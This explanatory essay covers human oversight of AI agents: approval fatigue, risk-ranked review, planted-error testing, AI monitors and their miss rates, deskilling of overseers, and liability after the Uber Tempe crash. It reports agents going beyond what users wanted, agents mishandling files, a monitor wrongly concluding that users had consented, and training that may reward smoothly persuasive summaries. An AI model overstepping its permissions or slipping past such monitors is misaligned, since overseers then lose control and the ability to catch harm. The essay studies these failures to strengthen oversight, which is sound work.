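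The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Those who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest, in which case fatigue explains only part of the decline. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was introducing an automatic replacement for the requests. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half.

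Many users avoid permission requests altogether. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the command would do (some reports involved both). A request to run a setup script, for instance, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

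Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers a more favourable interpretation. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users who have used it for 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary.

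Experienced users may well work this way, but the figures do not show that they catch dangerous actions. In the same study, users made 32% of interruptions to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Nobody counted the errors that users missed. Interrupting also works only if the user sees the action in time.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing an agent wears down the attention the task requires and, over months, the skill. They also describe a possible feedback loop in training, where developers often use human approval as a signal. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training can favour agents that write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which people then check even less. The paper presents no experiment showing that this happens. But if people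 approve most dangerous commands, developers should not treat approval as good evidence that an action was safe.

### Where to spend the clerk's time

Suppose the invoice-paying company wants the clerk to approve all 1,000 payments a day. At ten seconds each, this takes about 2.8 hours. That fits into a working day, but ten seconds is only enough to glance at the supplier's name and the amount.

Software could instead rank the payments by risk and send the clerk only the top 50. The same 2.8 hours would then allow 200 seconds for each, enough to open the purchase order and look for recent changes to the account number. The result depends on both the ranking and the clerk:

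share of harmful payments caught = share the ranking sends to the clerk × share of those the clerk recognises

If the ranking sends the clerk 90% of the harmful payments, the clerk cannot catch more than 90%, however careful the review. The table compares several arrangements that take the same total time. The 14% comes from Anthropic's test, and the other percentages are assumptions.

| Payments reviewed | Time for each | Harmful payments sent to the clerk | Of those, recognised | Caught overall |
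|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 10 seconds | 100% | 14% | 14% |
| Riskiest 50, good ranking | 200 seconds | 90% | 60% | 54% |
| Riskiest 50, poor ranking | 200 seconds | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Riskiest 17 | 10 minutes | 70% | 80% | 56% |

With the good ranking, the shorter list is better if the clerk recognises more than about 16% of the harmful payments on it. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by simulating a reviewer who tires, not by studying real reviewers. In the simulation, referring more actions to a person can make the system less safe.

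Ranking also makes harmful payments more common in the clerk's queue. If 0.1% of all payments are harmful, a good ranking raises their share of the queue to 1.8%, which may change how the clerk judges each case. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the same possibility for radiologists when AI sorts scans so that some lists contain more cancers than usual. A clerk who became more suspicious would catch more harmful payments but also hold up more legitimate ones.

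The ranking needs a definition of risk. For many agents, requiring approval only for irreversible actions is a good start. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its programming interface appear irreversible, so this rule would produce about eight approval requests per 1,000 actions. The invoice agent needs other criteria because most of its payments are difficult to reverse. The company could rank payments by amount, recent changes to the supplier's bank details and differences from previous invoices.

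Some developers already divide actions in this way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes three levels in OpenAI's web agent Operator, which asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks.

There is only indirect evidence that people examine requests more carefully when they receive fewer of them. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its individual permission requests. However, a user may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

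The wording of a request also matters. A clerk learns very little from "Submit payment batch", but "Pay €4,800 to supplier 218, whose account number changed five days ago" shows what the payment does and why it might be wrong.

### Planted errors, audits and rotation

Airports test baggage screeners by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. Software then tells the screener whether they found the weapon. These tests measure how many threats screeners miss and make them see threats more often.

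In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues reported that several attempts to stop volunteers missing rare targets in laboratory tests had failed. Short practice sessions with common targets and immediate feedback did work, and the volunteers continued to detect targets well when these became rare again.

The benefit may not last long in other kinds of work. In the coding experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had ended in a visible failure. When a task with correct code came between the failure and the defect, they fixed only 1 of 11. These numbers are small, and overall a visible failure made no difference to later performance. If the pattern is real, one reminder at the start of the day would not be enough.

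The company could plant five fake invoices a day. If they all reached the clerk's queue, they would raise the share of bad payments there from 1.8% to about 11%. Wolfe's volunteers missed 16% of targets at close to that level, compared with 30% when targets were rarer. Checking the fake invoices would add about 17 minutes to the clerk's day. The company should insert them before the ranking, so that they test the ranking as well as the clerk. The gateway must block payments on the fake invoices even if the clerk approves them.

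If a clerk catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the observed rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 39% to 78%. If the clerk catches 60 of 100, the range narrows to between 50% and 69%. The results also cover only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed planted error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that employers could use such monitoring for performance reviews, and that people may learn to score well on it instead of checking properly. Reporting results for the whole procedure, without naming individual clerks, would reduce both risks.

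Random audits add a later check by another person. They belong mainly to what *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls systemic oversight, which looks for patterns and changes the system or the way people work. Audits are poor at finding very rare harm. In the running example, a good ranking leaves about one harmful payment every ten days among the 950 a day that the clerk never sees, or about 25 in a year of 250 working days. An auditor who checked 20 of the 950 each day would find one about every two years.

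Audits are more useful for finding common faults and for showing the clerk which approvals were mistakes. In the coding experiment, participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the second three. The share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. The experiment had no comparison group without feedback, so practice may explain part of the increase. Participants' confidence barely changed, so they did not become much better at judging their own work even though they fixed more defects.

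Rotation reduces tiredness. Mackworth found that alternating half-hours of watching and rest prevented the decline he had seen in a continuous two-hour watch. Under European aviation rules, baggage screeners should not normally review images for more than 20 minutes at a time. The clerk's 2.8 hours could be divided into five periods of about 33 minutes, with other work in between. But rotation does little to reduce automation bias, because a rested colleague sees the same plausible suggestion.

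### AI monitors

An AI monitor is a second model that checks an agent's actions, and it can examine far more requests than a person can. Anthropic uses one in Claude Code's auto mode, which runs actions that the monitor classifies as safe and blocks the others. After a block, the agent tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software returns to manual approval.

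The monitor checked the same dangerous commands as the 1,053 testers and blocked 89% of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in other tests, the monitor blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from ordinary internal use and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. Anthropic says the monitor should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

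A monitor could filter invoices for the clerk. If it also flagged 0.4% of harmless payments, the clerk would get only about four false alarms a day and could examine each thoroughly. But these error rates come from programming, so the company would have to measure its own.

Critics object that AI monitors only move the problem of trust, because the company that could not rely on one language model now relies on two. The second model can have its own weaknesses, such as confirmation bias, which *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) studies in AI agents that judge other agents' work. The clerk may also trust the monitor too much and stop questioning payments that it lets through. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He wants more independent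 confirmation of Anthropic's results on attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads.

The objection is partly right, but a monitor is easier to test than a person. A company can run it on thousands of known cases before relying on it and repeat the test after every update. In Anthropic's study, the monitor's performance did not decline during long sessions. The company can also limit the monitor's input. Anthropic removes the agent's messages so that the agent's justifications for a bad action cannot affect the monitor's decision.

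Having a person check whatever the monitor allows may add little. The monitor missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers had refused only six of those, or about 5%. They had refused about 15% of the commands that the monitor blocked, so the commands that were hard for the monitor seem to have been hard for people too. Together, the testers and the monitor would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, hardly more than the 89.0% that the monitor stopped alone.

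The testers approved about 85% of the commands that the monitor blocked. They had seen no warning, and a clerk who knew the monitor had flagged a payment would probably do better. The company should still hold a flagged payment until the clerk records a reason for releasing it, so that inattention causes a delay instead of a loss.

Willison prefers to guard against harmful actions that both the monitor and the clerk miss by denying agents access to data and tools that could cause harm. The invoice company already does some of this with its approved supplier list and payment caps, which work even when nobody notices a problem.

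## How do overseers keep the skill to take over?

A supplier list and a payment cap limit what the company can lose, but if the agent is out of service for several days, the clerk still has to pay the urgent invoices by hand, perhaps two years after last doing so. The classic account of this problem is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on process plants and aircraft.

### Bainbridge's argument

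Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to operators, who must watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argues that this arrangement deprives operators of the practice they need to take over.

Physical skills fade without use. A practised operator moves a process to a new setting with a few actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects repeatedly, and a former expert who has spent years watching may perform like a novice again. Knowledge fades too, because people can quickly recall only what they use often. Operators learn how a plant behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result, so classroom teaching is a weak substitute. An operator who has only been watching also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant, but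 an operator responding to an alarm does not have that time.

Taking over requires more skill than routine work because something has usually gone wrong already. Operators get less practice as automation becomes more reliable, so Bainbridge suggests that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training. She also warns that the first overseers of an automated plant rely on skills they gained as manual operators, which their successors will not have.

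If Bainbridge is right, people who work with automation should become worse at working without it, and the skills they practise least should decline most.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, the French air accident investigation authority, published its findings in *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

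The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, and the pilot has to lower the nose. According to the BEA, the aircraft would at first practically have stayed level by itself, and needed only moderate inputs from the pilots to keep its wings horizontal.

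Instead, the co-pilot at the controls raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. The left-hand speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds. Soon after it recovered, a stall warning sounded for 54 seconds while the co-pilot kept pulling the nose up. The captain, who had left the cockpit before the failure, returned to find the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. The crew never diagnosed the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

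The design of the warning made things worse. The warning stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots and started again when the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose. At least twice, the co-pilot apparently responded by pulling the nose up again.

This co-pilot had flown 368 hours in the previous six months but had made only 16 landings, and on long flights the autopilot does nearly all the steering. About four months before the crash, the co-pilot had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed. The BEA found that crews knew the scenario in advance in this training, so it lacked the surprise of a real failure. Crews had minimal experience of stalls when they qualified on an aircraft type, and none in later refresher training. According to Flightglobal, the final report attributed the excessive inputs to startle and emotional shock, "amplified" by a lack of training in high-altitude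 handling.

The crash therefore only partly supports Bainbridge. It shows how badly a sudden handover can go, but the co-pilot seems to have lacked a skill that nobody had taught properly, rather than lost one through disuse. The BEA also noted that other crews had failed to react to brief stall warnings in similar incidents.

### What pilots forget

Evidence of forgetting has to come from pilots who once had the skill. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. All had originally learned to navigate by radio beacon without a flight computer, but none still practised it.

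The pilots' hand-flying was a little rusty but mostly sound. Their navigation was much worse. Without the flight computer, only one of the 16 completed an arrival, an approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing.

The researchers also blocked the airspeed system, much as ice had on Air France 447, and switched off the automatic alerts. Every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but 15 of the 16 followed the false reading until the stall warning went off, and eight set it off at least four times. Pilots who reported practising puzzling instrument readings in refresher training did no better. Casner and colleagues suggest that this training may cover only a few familiar failures.

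The results match those of a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, which Casner and colleagues describe. After four months without flying, pilots could still scan instruments and handle the controls, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, doing mental calculations and recognising abnormal situations. The 2014 study did not test its pilots at an earlier date or include a comparison group, so it cannot measure how much skill they had lost. The results are still worrying for the accounts department, because a clerk's work consists almost entirely of the kind of skill that fades.

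### Two colonoscopy studies that disagree

The most widely discussed evidence about AI comes from doctors who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks suspicious spots during a colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared procedures done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

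This was an observational study, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and diagnostic procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they could not tell whether doctors were hurrying. After AI was introduced, the detection rate in procedures that used it was 25.3%, also below the original 28.4%, although the difference could be due to chance. Busier clinics or a different mix of patients could explain both lower rates.

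The doctors also had little opportunity to lose their skills, because the centres switched the AI off on certain days and nearly half of the procedures in the second period took place without it. If the effect is real, it looks more like a change in attention than a loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it.

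In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through more than 5,000 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal of AI |
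|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group changed significantly between the first and last periods. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the doctors in their own study had stopped, so any loss may be temporary. But their result does not rule out a substantial loss, because the confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%.

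The October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study. In reply to letters about that study, the Polish team described it as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials. That description is fair, so companies should not cite the 6 points as the known loss from using AI.

### People who learn with AI

Bainbridge warned about successors who never do the work by hand. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with programmers learning an unfamiliar code library. Anthropic reports in its summary of the experiment that the 52 participants were mostly junior. A randomly chosen group had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request, and everyone then took a quiz without AI.

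The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. The largest gap was in debugging, the skill an overseer needs to explain why an agent's code is wrong. Participants without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them on their own, which may be how they learned.

How people used the assistant seems to matter. The four who handed all the coding to the AI averaged 39% on the quiz, while the seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65%. The groups are tiny and the programmers chose their own approach, so the more curious ones may simply have learned more. The quiz also came straight after the task, so it doesn't measure what anyone would remember a year later.

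*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar result from a logic-puzzle experiment. Participants who requested AI help performed worse once it was removed, and they requested it more often when it cost them less. Again, people who ask for help may differ from those who do not.

However, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies, though the study was retrospective and included only six doctors. The difference may depend on what the AI does. A trainee still has to examine a possible polyp after the AI draws a box around it, but has much less to learn from when an assistant writes a whole program.

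The company's safest course is to have a new clerk process invoices by hand for a few months before overseeing the agent. The clerk can ask an AI why an invoice looks wrong, but should not have it check the invoices.

### How nuclear plants and airlines keep people in practice

Reactor operators in the United States must regularly prove they can still do the job. Part 55 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules requires each plant to run a requalification programme in cycles of at most 24 months. Operators take a written examination in every cycle, with a pass mark of 80%, and an operating test every year. In the simulator part of that test, a crew handles a series of faults while examiners check whether it completes critical tasks. Operators who fail need further training and a new test before they return to licensed duties.

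The rules also require operators to work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each calendar quarter to keep their licences active. Anyone who falls short must spend at least 40 hours on shift under supervision before resuming. Nobody knows how much safety each part of this regime adds, because no country has run reactors with untrained operators for comparison. The regime is useful to other industries because it sets intervals, a pass mark and a consequence for failing.

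Airlines combine simulator sessions with manual flying in normal service. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow, for example when the workload is low. But this can train the wrong skill. Eleven of Casner's 16 pilots at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off but the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer, still on. They were practising the hand movements while a computer made the decisions. Only two switched everything off at least sometimes.

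Overseers also can't practise for some situations in normal service. At Air France 447's cruising altitude, aircraft spacing rules normally require pilots to leave automatic altitude control on, so they can learn to fly by hand there only in a simulator. The Independent reports that French investigators called in 2011 for mandatory training in manual flying at high altitude. Since 2019, US airlines have had to give pilots simulator training in full stalls and in flying by hand without reliable airspeed readings.

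Bainbridge recommended that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or train on a simulator where that is impossible. A simple simulator is enough to teach how a process generally behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies instead of specific responses.

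For medicine, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose scheduled periods with the AI switched off, in a letter that discusses the Polish study and shares its title. They also want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately. The second proposal is at least as important as the first. The Polish doctors already had regular days without AI, yet their detection rate apparently fell, which only a separate measurement could have revealed.

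### A programme for the clerk

The clerk in the running example is better placed to keep the skill than an airline pilot, because the agent refers 20 invoices on a normal day and each one requires some thought. If a better agent referred only two, the clerk would lose most of that practice. Even now, the clerk sees mainly odd cases and rarely handles an ordinary invoice from arrival to payment.

In a long outage, the clerk would also have to judge which invoices cannot wait, a skill they do not use on a normal day. At ten minutes each, one person can process 48 invoices in eight hours, but 1,000 arrive. To pick out the most urgent, such as those from suppliers about to stop deliveries, the clerk has to know the suppliers and the contracts.

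The programme below takes about 120 hours a year, or 7% of a 1,700-hour working year. The intervals are a judgement based on the evidence above. Four months without practice was enough to damage pilots' cognitive skills, so overseers take a test at least every three months and do the basic work every week.

| Exercise | Frequency and length | Requirement for staying on duty |
|---|---|---|
| Process 12 live invoices from arrival to payment without the agent | Weekly, 2 hours | Attend at least 10 of every 13 sessions |
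| Diagnose an unfamiliar fault on a test copy of the system | Monthly, 1 hour | None, so that people can experiment |
| Check 40 invoices, 20 of them faulty | Every three months, 2¼ hours | Find at least 16 faults and reject at most 4 sound invoices |
| Stop the agent without warning, establish what it has paid and choose the urgent invoices | Every three months, 1¾ hours | Complete every critical step, including suspending the agent's login |

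During the weekly session, the clerk should not see the agent's suggestions. Otherwise the exercise resembles flying by hand with the flight director on. Afterwards, the clerk can compare their results with the agent's, which gives the feedback Bainbridge considered essential. The faults in the monthly session should change each time, and somebody other than the clerk should choose them.

Without the limit on rejected invoices, a clerk who rejected all 40 would get full marks. The pass mark of 16 out of 20 is 80%, the same as in the written examination for reactor operators. With only 20 faults, luck affects the score. The table gives the chance of finding fewer than 16, assuming the clerk is equally likely to spot each fault.

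| Share of faults the clerk finds in the long run | Chance of failing one test | Chance of failing two in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4% | 0.2% |
| 80% | 37% | 14% |
| 60% | 95% | 90% |

One failed test is therefore a weak reason to remove a competent clerk. A reasonable rule is to repeat the test with new invoices within a week, while a colleague confirms the clerk's approvals. After a second failure, the clerk stops overseeing the agent until they retrain and pass. Someone who misses a critical step in the takeover exercise should stop overseeing the agent at once, since the next real fault may come before the retest.

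Half of the test invoices are faulty, far more than in the clerk's normal queue, and people find common errors more easily than rare ones. The test therefore shows whether the clerk can recognise a fault when looking for one. The company still needs the planted errors described in the previous section to find out whether the clerk does so on an ordinary day. Results from the planted errors should stay anonymous, but this test has to name people because the company uses it to decide who may oversee the agent. The company should keep the scores out of pay and promotion decisions, or clerks will have a reason to cheat.

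Letting the clerk use AI in the test would defeat its purpose, even though they have AI at work. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of 10,419 competitive programmers, explains why. Programmers who use AI in place of practice can produce the same work with AI as those who use it to support practice, while differing from them in skill. The study's results are consistent with AI-free contests screening out those who used AI in place of practice.

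### What Articles 4 and 26(2) require

Article 4 of the AI Act originally required providers and deployers to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus replaced this with a duty to take measures that support the development of AI literacy. The practical difference is smaller than it sounds, because "to their best extent" meant the original article did not guarantee a result either. But the original did set a sufficient level of literacy as the target, and a regulator could judge an employer's efforts against it. Under the new wording, an employer that offers a sensible course has a good case that it has complied, even if some staff learn little.

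Neither version addresses how overseers keep the skill to take over. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities and risks. A clerk could know a lot about language models but still have forgotten how to run a payment by hand.

Article 26(2) comes closer. It requires deployers to put competent, trained people in charge of overseeing high-risk systems and to give them the necessary support, but it prescribes no test, interval or pass mark. The natural reading is that overseers must be competent for as long as they do the job, so a deployer that tested them once, years ago, would have trouble showing that it complies. However, Article 14 lists what overseers must be able to do, such as interpreting the output and stopping the system, and the list does not include doing the work without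 the system. A deployer could argue that overseers don't need manual skill wherever stopping the system is enough. For the invoice agent, which is probably not high-risk, only Article 4 applies.

### Are some skills no longer worth keeping?

Losing a skill may not matter when a tool does the work reliably. Few people can still extract a square root by hand, for example, and hardly anyone minds. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre bluntly dismisses concern about lost skills with "who cares if more cancer is identified". Van de Sande and colleagues argue more carefully that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and give more attention to others. A doctor might watch less closely for polyps and spend more effort on exposing the whole bowel wall. They call this skill reallocation and consider it unsafe only if the institution fails to preserve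 the abilities people need when the automation is missing, degraded or misleading.

The argument works if the person and the AI together do better than the person did before. That is doubtful in the Polish centres, where doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of procedures before AI was introduced and 25.3% with it. Budzyń and colleagues cite pooled trials from elsewhere that show a gain of about 8 percentage points with AI, but they suggest that part of this gain may come from doctors in the comparison groups performing worse than they used to.

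The consequences of an AI failure also matter. A calculator rarely gives a wrong answer without warning, and it is easy to replace. Pilots at 35,000 feet cannot wait for a new autopilot. Payments fall in between, because most suppliers can wait a few days.

At €40 an hour, 120 hours of practice cost the company €4,800 a year. If a long outage happens once in ten years and outages are the only reason to practise, the clerk's skill would have to save €48,000 each time to cover the cost, which it probably would not do at a small company. Practice is easier to justify if it also helps the clerk recognise bad payments on ordinary days. That is plausible, given that advanced programmers fixed many more hidden defects than beginners did in the coding experiment of the previous section.

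The clerk can therefore safely forget some things, such as how to type payment details quickly or use the old accounting screens. The clerk should still remember what a genuine invoice from each major supplier looks like, because that knowledge is needed both to check the agent's work and to take over from the agent. If the company decides to give up manual processing altogether, it should take the clerk out of its outage plan and arrange a substitute, such as a payments firm that can start within a day.

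## Who answers for the harm when an AI system acts?

Even a clerk who passes every test will eventually let a bad payment through, and someone will have to bear the loss. The clerk is easy to blame because they were the last person who could have stopped it.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, applies the term to a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, although they had only limited control over it. This moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest operator. It can arise without anyone intending it, from the way a system divides up the work or the way reporters describe an accident.

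One of Elish's examples is the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted down in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level, wrongly inferred that there was too much, and shut off pumps that the automatic system had started. Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures", though it also found systemic problems at the plant. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but their instruments had given them wrong information, and managers had ignored recurring trouble with the filter that started the accident.

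An operator can therefore make a mistake and still receive too much of the blame. Judging whether that has happened requires comparing each party's share of the blame with its share of the control.

### Six seconds in Tempe

Elish's article opens with a crash in Tempe, Arizona, where an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg on the night of 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental self-driving system. Its only occupant, Rafaela Vasquez, was an operator assigned to watch the road and take over when necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the final seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

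| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg about 350 feet (107 metres) ahead and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down towards the centre console |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
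| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts to slow down gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

Each time the system reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving across the road. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators for that situation.

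Uber had added the one-second pause because it feared that the car would brake hard for false alarms. The operator received no alert when the pause began. After the pause, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not merely to reduce the speed of impact. Uber had also arranged for Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars and brake commands could conflict. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors and had an interest in a good result, but a separate track test by the British research centre Thatcham supported its findings.

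Uber had thus left emergency braking mainly to the operator. Vasquez spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, and the NTSB found that a phone had streamed a television show throughout. Her lawyers said she was looking at a work messaging program on one phone while the show played on another, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). On either account she was not watching the road, and the NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

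Uber had made inattention more likely and harder to detect. Each car carried two operators until the autumn of 2017, about five months before the crash, when Uber gave both jobs to one person. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage, and investigators found no sign that anyone had ever checked Vasquez's. The self-driving division had no safety department and no formal safety plan.

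The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak supervision of testing.

### Who paid for it

Sheila Polk, a prosecutor from another Arizona county, reviewed the case because the local office had previously worked with Uber. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and gave no reasons. Local prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash (Fortune, 2019).

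At Vasquez's sentencing, NHPR reports, the prosecutor said she "had one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road. But according to the NTSB, the sole operator also had to note unusual events on a tablet, which meant looking away from the road from time to time.

Vasquez had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, since she could see the road and would have had time to brake if she had been looking. It would therefore be wrong to treat her as a mere scapegoat. But the division of criminal blame does fit Elish's description, because all of it fell on Vasquez, although Uber had removed the second operator, switched off the Volvo's automatic braking and left the footage unwatched. Uber did pay compensation for the harm. The party that pays compensation may not be the one that is punished, so an organisation has to plan for both.

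The family might also have had trouble proving their case. US law bars litigants from using any part of an NTSB report as evidence in a damages suit over the accident. If the family had gone to trial, they would have had to prove Uber's failings from other material, much of it in Uber's hands.

### What changes in the EU on 9 December 2026

The new EU rules on defective products make that kind of proof easier. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. The manufacturer is liable regardless of fault, so a victim has to prove only that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it.

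The European Parliament and Council's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) lists software as a product. Its recitals add that this includes software supplied over the internet, and that a provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity.

Once a claimant has made a claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes that the product was defective if

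- the defendant does not disclose that evidence;
- the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage; or
- an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.

In technically complex cases, the court must also presume a defect or its causal link to the damage if the claimant shows that it is likely but faces excessive difficulty in proving it. The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions.

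The second item in the list could give the AI Act some force in private disputes. Once the high-risk duties apply, a court might presume that a system is defective if it lacks the stop function that Article 14 requires. But the disclosure rule covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so a provider that never kept a useful log may have little to hand over. The claimant would then depend on the presumption for complex cases.

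Article 13 of the directive is relevant to the moral crumple zone because it says a manufacturer's liability to the victim does not shrink when a third party also contributed to the damage. If a company's test car caused the same crash in Europe under the new rules, and a court found the car defective, the operator's inattention would not reduce what the company owed the family. The court could reduce the award for the victim's own fault, such as crossing in an unsafe place.

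A manufacturer that still controls software updates also remains liable for defects that arise after the sale from a bad update or the lack of a necessary safety update. It can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, though member states may restrict or exclude this defence. AI developers will presumably try it for unexpected model behaviour. It should be hard to use where testers could have found the behaviour before release, because the defence fails if anyone could have discovered the defect, even if the manufacturer did not.

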